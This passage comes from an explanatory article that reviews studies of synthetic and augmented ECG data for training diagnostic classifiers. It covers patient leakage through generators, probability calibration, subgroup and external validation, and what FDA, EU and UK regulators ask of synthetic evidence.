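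$$x_{\text{new}} = x_a + \lambda\,(x_b - x_a), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Every voltage in an interpolated heartbeat lies between the corresponding voltages of the two originals, so the method can't produce an ST segment higher than the highest in the training data. An expert reviewed the interpolated ECGs and found them plausible, but they clustered closely around the real ones.

SMOTE raised the number of Brugada heartbeats in training from 594 to 1,772. Accuracy and F1 barely changed, going from 92.2% to 92.1% and from 0.837 to 0.840. Sensitivity rose from 76.2% to 78.9% while specificity fell from 97.9% to 96.8%, about the same change that a slightly lower classification threshold would have produced.

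The team also tried SMOTE after eight kinds of pretraining on real ECGs. Across all nine comparisons, SMOTE changed F1 by between −0.033 and +0.024, averaging about +0.006.

Pretraining on real ECGs helped more than SMOTE. The best classifier first learned to distinguish right bundle branch block from normal ECGs, using recordings from 19,472 other patients at the same hospital. This raised F1 to 0.908 and accuracy to 95.4%, although the extra recordings had no Brugada labels. The classifier could learn from variation between thousands of patients during pretraining, while SMOTE could only mix heartbeats from 44 patients.

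A harder test used 611 ECGs from another hospital, all from people with conditions that resemble Brugada syndrome, so every Brugada diagnosis was a false positive.

| Pretraining on real ECGs | F1 without SMOTE | F1 with SMOTE | False alarms without SMOTE | False alarms with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 | 0.840 | 157 (26%) | 187 (31%) |
| PTB-XL diagnoses | 0.841 | 0.865 | 362 (59%) | 45 (7%) |
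| Bundle branch block or normal | 0.908 | 0.913 | 122 (20%) | 418 (68%) |

SMOTE eliminated most of the false alarms in one version and more than tripled them in another, while F1 on the original hospital's patients barely changed. Nothing in the method explains the reversal. It may have depended on random factors in training, such as the order of the data, and repeating each version with several seeds would show how much. These results also mean that a small gain at one hospital is weak evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

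Saleh and colleagues also tried a neural generator, a variational autoencoder. An expert rejected its ECGs because the leads were inconsistent with each other, so the team never used them for training. They did not compare SMOTE with repeating existing examples or with class weights.

### Photographs of paper ECGs

Because the heartbeats in GenECG are real, augmentation with its images adds real patients as well as artificial shadows and creases.

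Bodagh and colleagues trained a network on clean images to distinguish normal from abnormal ECGs, then fine-tuned it on 172 GenECG images. They tested both versions on 79 photographed ECGs from a teaching website and Google searches, and on 400 clean images of real ECGs. The table gives the AUROC with its 95% confidence interval.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
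| 79 photographed real ECGs | 0.647 (0.520 to 0.774) | 0.821 (0.730 to 0.913) |
| 400 clean real ECGs | 0.956 (0.936 to 0.977) | 0.896 (0.864 to 0.928) |

The improvement on the photographs may be real even though the intervals overlap. If the two scores were independent, the gain of 0.174 would be about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Both versions were tested on the same 79 images, so a paired test would probably give stronger evidence.

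The drop in performance on clean images is better established, because those intervals don't overlap. The network was clearly worse than before at its original task, though Bodagh and colleagues take the score of 0.896 as a sign that it had not overfitted. Mixing clean images into the fine-tuning data might have prevented the drop.

Fine-tuning on the clean versions of the same 172 ECGs, which are also in GenECG, would have been a useful control. A similar gain from those images would mean that the extra patients mattered more than the simulated photography. The gain also depended on the test set. AUROC rose by 0.353 on 43 other GenECG images, about twice the gain on real photographs.

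A larger study, *A Deep Learning Pipeline Using Synthetic Data to Improve Interpretation* (Wang, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2025), isolates the contribution of the synthetic images more clearly. It describes the winning entry in a competition to diagnose ECG images. The table shows the AUROC for three ways of preparing the network before its final training.

| Extra training images | Public validation set | Hidden test set |
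|---|---|---|
| None | 0.834 | 0.817 |
| Real ECG images | 0.868 | 0.873 |
| Real and synthetic ECG images | 0.875 | 0.868 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the real images. The synthetic images raised the score slightly on one set and lowered it slightly on the other, even though the competition's images came from GenECG and so resembled the synthetic ones.

After further tuning, the team scored 0.968 on the hidden set with synthetic images made from PTB-XL and 0.943 with images from another collection. The team warns that the higher score may be too optimistic because the competition's test images were also made from PTB-XL.

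### Would copies have done as well?

Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, compared adding generated data with simply repeating real records. They took samples of 50 and 350 records from 13 datasets, added synthetic records from seven generators, and tested classifiers trained on the result on 10,000 real records. The data were tables of patient records, such as hospital discharges and insurance claims, so the results may not carry over to heart signals.

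The benefit depended heavily on the classifier. The best augmentation raised the average AUROC of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, by 0.076 with 50 records and by 0.008 with 350. For TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables, the corresponding gains were only 0.009 and 0.001, and neither was statistically significant.

The team then gave TabPFN randomly repeated real records instead of synthetic ones, and found no significant difference. They conclude that the gains came mainly from the larger sample size. This goes further than the evidence, because TabPFN had hardly gained anything from augmentation. They didn't report the same control for LightGBM, which had gained substantially. Decision-tree software often requires a minimum number of records before it will split a group, so copies alone could plausibly have helped LightGBM.

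Another result from the same study suggests that outside knowledge matters. With 50 records, LightGBM's AUROC rose about 0.02 more when the synthetic data came from language models pretrained on other text than when it came from generators trained only on those records.

In the muscle-signal experiment by Jiang and colleagues, adding generated signals improved accuracy more than adding copies of the training data. ECG studies rarely include this comparison, although it takes almost no extra work.

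### When gains appear

Several teams varied the amount of real data within one experiment, which is more informative than comparing different diseases. Nonaka and Seita reduced the number of real cases in training, in some runs to a single ECG. Pretraining helped more as the real cases became fewer for all four conditions, including atrial fibrillation, where it had been slightly harmful with the full data.

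Yoo found a similar pattern when pretraining networks on synthetic data to mark the P, QRS and T waves. With 56 real recordings, the average overlap between marked and correct T waves was 0.75 without pretraining and about 0.89 with it. But nearly all of that gap came from one failed run among the four without pretraining. The other three averaged 0.89, so pretraining prevented a failure but did not improve a typical network. With 555 real recordings, the network trained only on real data did slightly better on T waves than the pretrained one.

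Yoo also compared random simulator settings with settings selected to imitate normal hearts and bundle branch blocks. With 56 recordings, the selected settings improved the overlap by less than 0.01. For this task, at least, the general shape of a heartbeat seems to have mattered more for training the networks than accurate detail.

In the Brugada study, training on 80% of the patients instead of 25% raised the accuracy without augmentation to 96.6%, and SMOTE again gave no consistent improvement. Sahoo and colleagues also saw almost no change in average AUROC when they added generated ECGs to a single real fold of PTB-XL, although a gain for a rare diagnosis might not show in the average.

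For diseases with fewer than about 50 real cases, pretraining on simulated ECGs has raised average F1 by 0.04 to 0.19 with unadjusted decision thresholds. With roughly 650 to 1,000 cases, the change has ranged from −0.02 to +0.04. Interpolating between the heartbeats of a few dozen patients has added almost nothing. A team with 40 patients should start with class weights, a suitable threshold and pretraining on real ECGs of related conditions, and keep synthetic signals only if they improve the results further.

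## Is the resulting classifier safe for real patients?

A classifier with a good average AUROC can still miss twice as many heart attacks as the software it replaces, or give probabilities that are 25 times too high. It may also work well at one hospital and badly at another. To find these faults, researchers have to test it on real patients whose recordings were not used to train the classifier or the generator. Regulators have published little about synthetic data, and so far they treat it mainly as a supplement to evidence from real patients.

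### What an average AUROC leaves out

Suppose 10,000 patients have an ECG and 2% of them have an infarction. A classifier with 90% sensitivity misses 20 of the 200 infarctions. If a second version, trained on generated signals, has 80% sensitivity, it misses 40.

The AUROC might barely change. Suppose that both versions clear 90% of the healthy patients and differ only in how they score the 20 extra people whom the second version misses. The first version scored those 20 above 92% of healthy patients, and the second scores them above 85%. That puts them on the wrong side of the threshold, but they make up only a tenth of the diseased patients, so the AUROC falls by

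$$0.10 \times (0.92 - 0.85) = 0.007$$

Researchers could easily dismiss that as noise. The 95% interval for the AUROC was ±0.009 when Sahoo and colleagues trained classifiers on one real fold of PTB-XL.

A macro-average hides even more because, as with the TSTR scores above, a failure on one dangerous diagnosis barely changes it.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. In the example, each version wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 healthy patients. The better version correctly flags 180 patients, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

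Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, distinguish four properties that papers often conflate. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well the scores rank sick people above healthy ones. Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities match the observed risk. Clinical utility depends on what happens when doctors act at a given threshold. The fourth property, better outcomes, requires evidence that using the software improves care. A TSTR or augmentation study that reports only AUROC has tested only discrimination.

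### Patients who leak through the generator

Researchers normally keep all of a patient's recordings in one fold, so that they don't test a classifier on people it trained on. But if a team trains the generator on all the patients before dividing them, the synthetic signals used to train the classifier can still carry features of the test patients, along with their diagnoses.

For example, suppose that a classifier trained on real recordings catches 70% of diseased patients it has never encountered. The team then adds signals from a generator that was trained on the test patients too and has produced close copies of 40% of their ECGs. If the classifier now recognises 95% of the copied patients and still 70% of the others, its measured sensitivity is

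$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 80\%$$

The team would report a gain of ten points, but the classifier would still miss 30 of every 100 new patients. This error is worse than ordinary noise because it always favours the synthetic data. The comparison classifier is trained only on real recordings from the training patients, so the leak cannot raise its score. Even if the generator copied only 8% of the test patients, the leak would add two points, enough to make useless signals look slightly helpful.

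The order of the work prevents this:

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups before fitting anything.
2. Use only the training group to fit the generator, the scaling of the signals and any filter that discards bad output.
3. Use real recordings from the validation group to choose the classifier, its threshold and any correction to its probabilities.
4. Run the test group once, at the end.

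Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff kept to the second step by training their generators on eight folds of PTB-XL and testing on a ninth. This is harder with a ready-made generator. A team that downloads one trained on the whole of MIMIC-IV-ECG can't use any patient from that collection for a clean test, however it divides the recordings afterwards. Anyone who publishes a generator or a synthetic dataset should therefore also identify the patients whose data they used, at least by record number.

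Aziz and colleagues apply the same principle to simpler kinds of augmentation, because altered versions of one person's signal still share that person's biology and recording conditions. They describe a study that diagnosed Parkinson's disease from people's voices and repeated rare examples only within the training folds. Its accuracy was 83% to 87%, which is lower than in many studies that split recordings at random but a better guide to performance on new people.

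Researchers can check whether a leak has happened by finding the test patients whose ECGs are closest to a synthetic signal. These patients may be typical and easy to diagnose even without augmentation, so researchers can compare how much augmentation improves the classifier's performance on them and on the other patients. If it helps only the patients with a near copy, the gain probably comes from the leak.

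### Thresholds and probabilities

A threshold that gives 90% sensitivity on generated signals may give a very different sensitivity on real patients. In the heart-sound study, the classifier missed more of the synthetic abnormal clips than of the real ones. If a generator produced textbook cases, the classifier would instead miss more of the real ones, and the hospital would miss more disease than it expected. Researchers should therefore set the threshold using data from real validation patients.

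The probabilities need correcting too if the training data had an artificial mix of diagnoses. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier outputs, $\pi_s$ the share of diseased cases in its training data and $\pi$ the share among the patients who will use it. The corrected probability $p$ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Suppose half of the synthetic training ECGs showed the disease, but only 2% of real patients have it. For an output of 50%, the corrected odds are 1 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and the corrected probability is 0.0204/1.0204, or 2%. This matches the rate among all patients because an output of 50% after balanced training means the ECG gives no evidence either way.

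| Output after balanced training | Corrected for 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 98% | 50% |

A doctor who took the uncorrected 90% at face value would treat a patient as almost certainly ill when the real chance is about one in six. The correction doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUROC is the same with or without it and can't be used to detect that it was forgotten. The right correction also depends on how common the disease is where the classifier is used. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have the disease, an uncorrected output of 50% means a 10% chance of disease.

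The formula assumes that the generated ECGs of each class look like real ones and that only the proportions of the classes are wrong. If the generator exaggerates the disease, the corrected probabilities are still wrong. Suppose a sign appears in 95% of generated infarctions but only 70% of real ones, and in 5% of healthy ECGs, both generated and real. For a patient without the sign, the corrected probability of infarction is about 0.1%. Among 10,000 real patients, 60 of the 200 with infarctions and 9,310 of the 9,800 with healthy hearts lack the sign, so the classifier would understate their true risk, which is 60 in 9,370, or 0.6%.

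Only real patients can expose this. Researchers can sort them by predicted risk and count how many in each group had the disease. Among 1,000 patients with predictions of about 2%, around 20 should be ill. A common summary fits a line to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With perfect calibration, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. The prevalence correction only changes $a$. A slope $b$ below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as I would expect from training on cases that are too clear-cut.

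Calibrated probabilities also give a principled way to choose the threshold. If missing a case is $r$ times as bad as raising a false alarm, flagging a patient is worthwhile when $p\,r$ is greater than $1-p$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If a missed infarction is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 2% risk. Applying that threshold to the uncorrected outputs would flag everyone with a true risk above about 0.04%, which could be nearly every patient in the hospital.

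### Dangerous conditions and smaller groups

A hospital needs to know the classifier's sensitivity for each condition that can kill quickly, and how many real cases were used to measure it. Nonaka and Seita's atrial flutter test had 12 cases. A classifier that caught all 12 would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval would go down to 74%. Showing that sensitivity is at least 90% takes 36 cases if the classifier catches every one, and more if it misses any.

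Averages over patients can mislead, just as averages over diseases can. If 60% of the people with infarctions are men, a classifier that catches 93% of the men's infarctions and 73% of the women's has an overall sensitivity of 85%. Researchers should therefore report results by age, sex and ethnic group, but some of these groups may contain too few cases. Of the 200 infarctions in the earlier example, 80 would be in women, and dividing those into three equal age bands would leave about 27 in each. Even if the classifier caught every infarction in one band, there would be too few to show that its sensitivity is at least 90%.

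SSSD-ECG receives a list of diagnoses but not the patient's age or sex, so nobody can check directly whether the infarctions it generates for training include enough that resemble those of older women. Supplying that information doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Sahoo and colleagues gave a version of the model the patient's sex, it reproduced the relations between leads less accurately than the original. Filling gaps in the test set with generated patients wouldn't help, because a generator that simulates one group poorly would produce bad test data for that group as well as bad training data.

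### Other hospitals and other machines

Classifiers often perform worse outside the sites where they were developed, even when all their training data is real. Aziz and colleagues describe one trained on 72,618 ECGs to detect chronic kidney disease. Its AUROC was 0.885 on new patients in the internal test and 0.861 on 10,476 patients from a community hospital. Another model, which combines heart scans, ECGs and laboratory results to detect coronary artery disease, fell from 0.89 to 0.83. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn of "catastrophic performance drops" at sites with different ECG machines unless software standardises the recordings first.

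More signals from the same generator are unlikely to solve this, because they reflect the same hospital's machines and patients. A simulator's designers can deliberately vary the noise, filtering and electrode positions, but they have to know which variations matter.

External validation also requires a hospital whose recordings were not used to train the generator. Suppose hospital A releases synthetic ECGs, and a company trains a classifier on them and tests it on hospital A's real patients. The company never trained on hospital A's real recordings, but the classifier has still learned patterns particular to that hospital through the generator, so the test is not external.

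Most of the ECG experiments in the last two sections tested their classifiers on other recordings from the collection used for training. Saleh and colleagues tested their Brugada classifiers on recordings from a second hospital, but none of its patients had the syndrome, so the test couldn't measure missed cases. The photographs that Bodagh and colleagues found online also came from outside the training collection. But people usually post an ECG because it shows something interesting, so these photographs don't represent any hospital's patients.

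Both tests used stored recordings, which can't show how doctors respond to the classifier. A hospital could first run a classifier on new patients without showing anyone its output, then compare that output with the final diagnoses. This would reveal any problems the classifier has with the hospital's current machines and mix of patients before it could affect anyone's care. Testing whether the classifier improves care requires comparing patients whose doctors see its output with patients whose doctors don't.

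### What regulators ask for

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) briefly addresses synthetic data. It asks companies that rely on such data to explain in detail how they generated the data and why they are fit for purpose. Baschet and colleagues point out that the agency doesn't yet treat synthetic patients as a separate category of evidence.

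In the draft's general recommendations, the FDA says developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval, and developers should analyse results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment.

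The agency describes synthetic data as generally containing no real or specific information about individuals, and a generator's output no longer fits that description if it includes memorised recordings. The agency also suggests telling users when the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If a classifier was trained on 1,000 posterior infarctions generated from the 17 real recordings in PTB-XL, the honest number to report would be 17.

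The guidance isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA also has a research programme on supplementing patient data with synthetic data, but the tools and papers listed on its page *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* all concern medical imaging, such as simulated mammograms.

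In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on the separate question of how to regulate devices that themselves contain generative AI. That category would probably include a product that generates missing ECG leads for a doctor to read, but not a conventional classifier trained on generated ECGs.

European law leaves more to interpretation. Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*, conclude that the EU's medical device regulations don't explicitly prohibit synthetic data as a supporting part of the clinical evidence. This doesn't mean that regulators would accept it. They also found no drug or device that had reached the market based solely or mainly on the output of a generator trained on patient data.

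Pasculli and colleagues distinguish such generators from models built on known biology, whose results regulators have long accepted when assessing drugs. On that view, a physical simulation like MedalCare-XL has a more familiar justification than a GAN, although its bundle branch blocks misled cardiologists.

The most detailed British advice comes from an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) present the group's conclusions in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*. These conclusions aren't official guidance and deal mainly with tables of patient data. They write that in most cases regulatory evidence shouldn't rest purely on synthetic data. They ask companies to rate their reliance on it, from adding synthetic data to an already large real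 dataset (level 1) to depending mainly on synthetic data (level 4). Interpolating or boosting a small real dataset, as Saleh and colleagues did for Brugada syndrome, is level 3.

The group also advises companies to rely less on synthetic data as the risk of the device increases. That is sensible but hard to follow for diseases like Brugada syndrome, which are dangerous enough to require strong real evidence but so rare that little of it is available. Reich and colleagues allow companies to fill some gaps by collecting more data once a device is on sale. If a classifier might miss a fatal disease, I think companies should also test it on real patients before selling it, even if the test is small.

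### The *JMIR Cardio* proposals

Baschet and colleagues end their 2026 viewpoint in *JMIR Cardio* with four proposals for cardiology research:

- **Three kinds of validation.** Every publication that uses synthetic cardiology data should test fidelity (including the shape of the QRS complex in ECGs), utility and privacy. For utility, the TSTR result should match the result of training on real data. The privacy tests should include attempts to identify who was in the training data and to reconstruct sensitive facts about them.
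- **Subgroup reporting.** Researchers should give results for each relevant demographic group as well as the whole population.
- **A stated intended use.** Each dataset should come with a record of the purpose for which someone validated it.
- **Acceptability thresholds.** Cardiology societies and regulators should agree on how good synthetic evidence has to be, starting with lower-stakes uses such as pretraining.

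The case for common standards is strong. Baschet and colleagues cite a review that found dozens of ways to measure the usefulness of synthetic medical data but only a few to measure privacy risk, which many studies didn't assess. The ECG studies here also lack common standards, with different Fréchet distances, unexplained comparison signals and reader tests without controls.

A stated intended use may be the most valuable of the four, because it would discourage people from treating one good score as a general endorsement. GenECG's images, for instance, can help software handle photographed paper ECGs, but they provide no new heartbeats. *Scorecards for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (2024) similarly proposes a short report to accompany each synthetic dataset, with seven criteria that go beyond statistical similarity. It argues that current measures can overlook small artefacts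 that cause a trained model to make wrong predictions.

Requiring the same three tests everywhere is harder to defend, because the viewpoint itself distinguishes data that stand in for a real dataset from data that simulate unobserved cases. Nonaka and Seita's simulated heartbeats would fail most tests of fidelity, but pretraining on them helped networks recognise atrial flutter. Their simulator also had no training patients for an attacker to identify. For augmentation, the relevant test is whether real and synthetic data together beat real data alone, which TSTR doesn't measure. Since Baschet and colleagues describe the three tests as minimum reporting standards, a study might satisfy them by reporting a poor result and explaining why it doesn't matter for the intended use.

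The British group also takes a different view of privacy. Reich and colleagues would put fidelity ahead of privacy measures such as differential privacy when generating the data, and protect patients by restricting access instead. The two positions are compatible if a company keeps the synthetic recordings on a secure system, but they conflict if a hospital wants to publish the data, because it can't then control access and may have to give up some fidelity to protect patients.

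The four proposals also leave out calibration and testing at outside hospitals. A study could follow all four by reporting AUROCs for men and women at a single hospital, even if its software reported a 2% risk as 50%.

The thresholds will be the hardest part to settle, and Baschet and colleagues suggest no numbers. One possible rule is that adding or substituting synthetic data must not lower the sensitivity for a dangerous condition by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose that the old and new classifiers are really equally sensitive but disagree about 10% of diseased patients. With a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the test then needs

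$$n = 0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 247$$

real patients with that condition. For infarction in general, a large hospital could find them. For posterior infarction, all of PTB-XL would supply 17.
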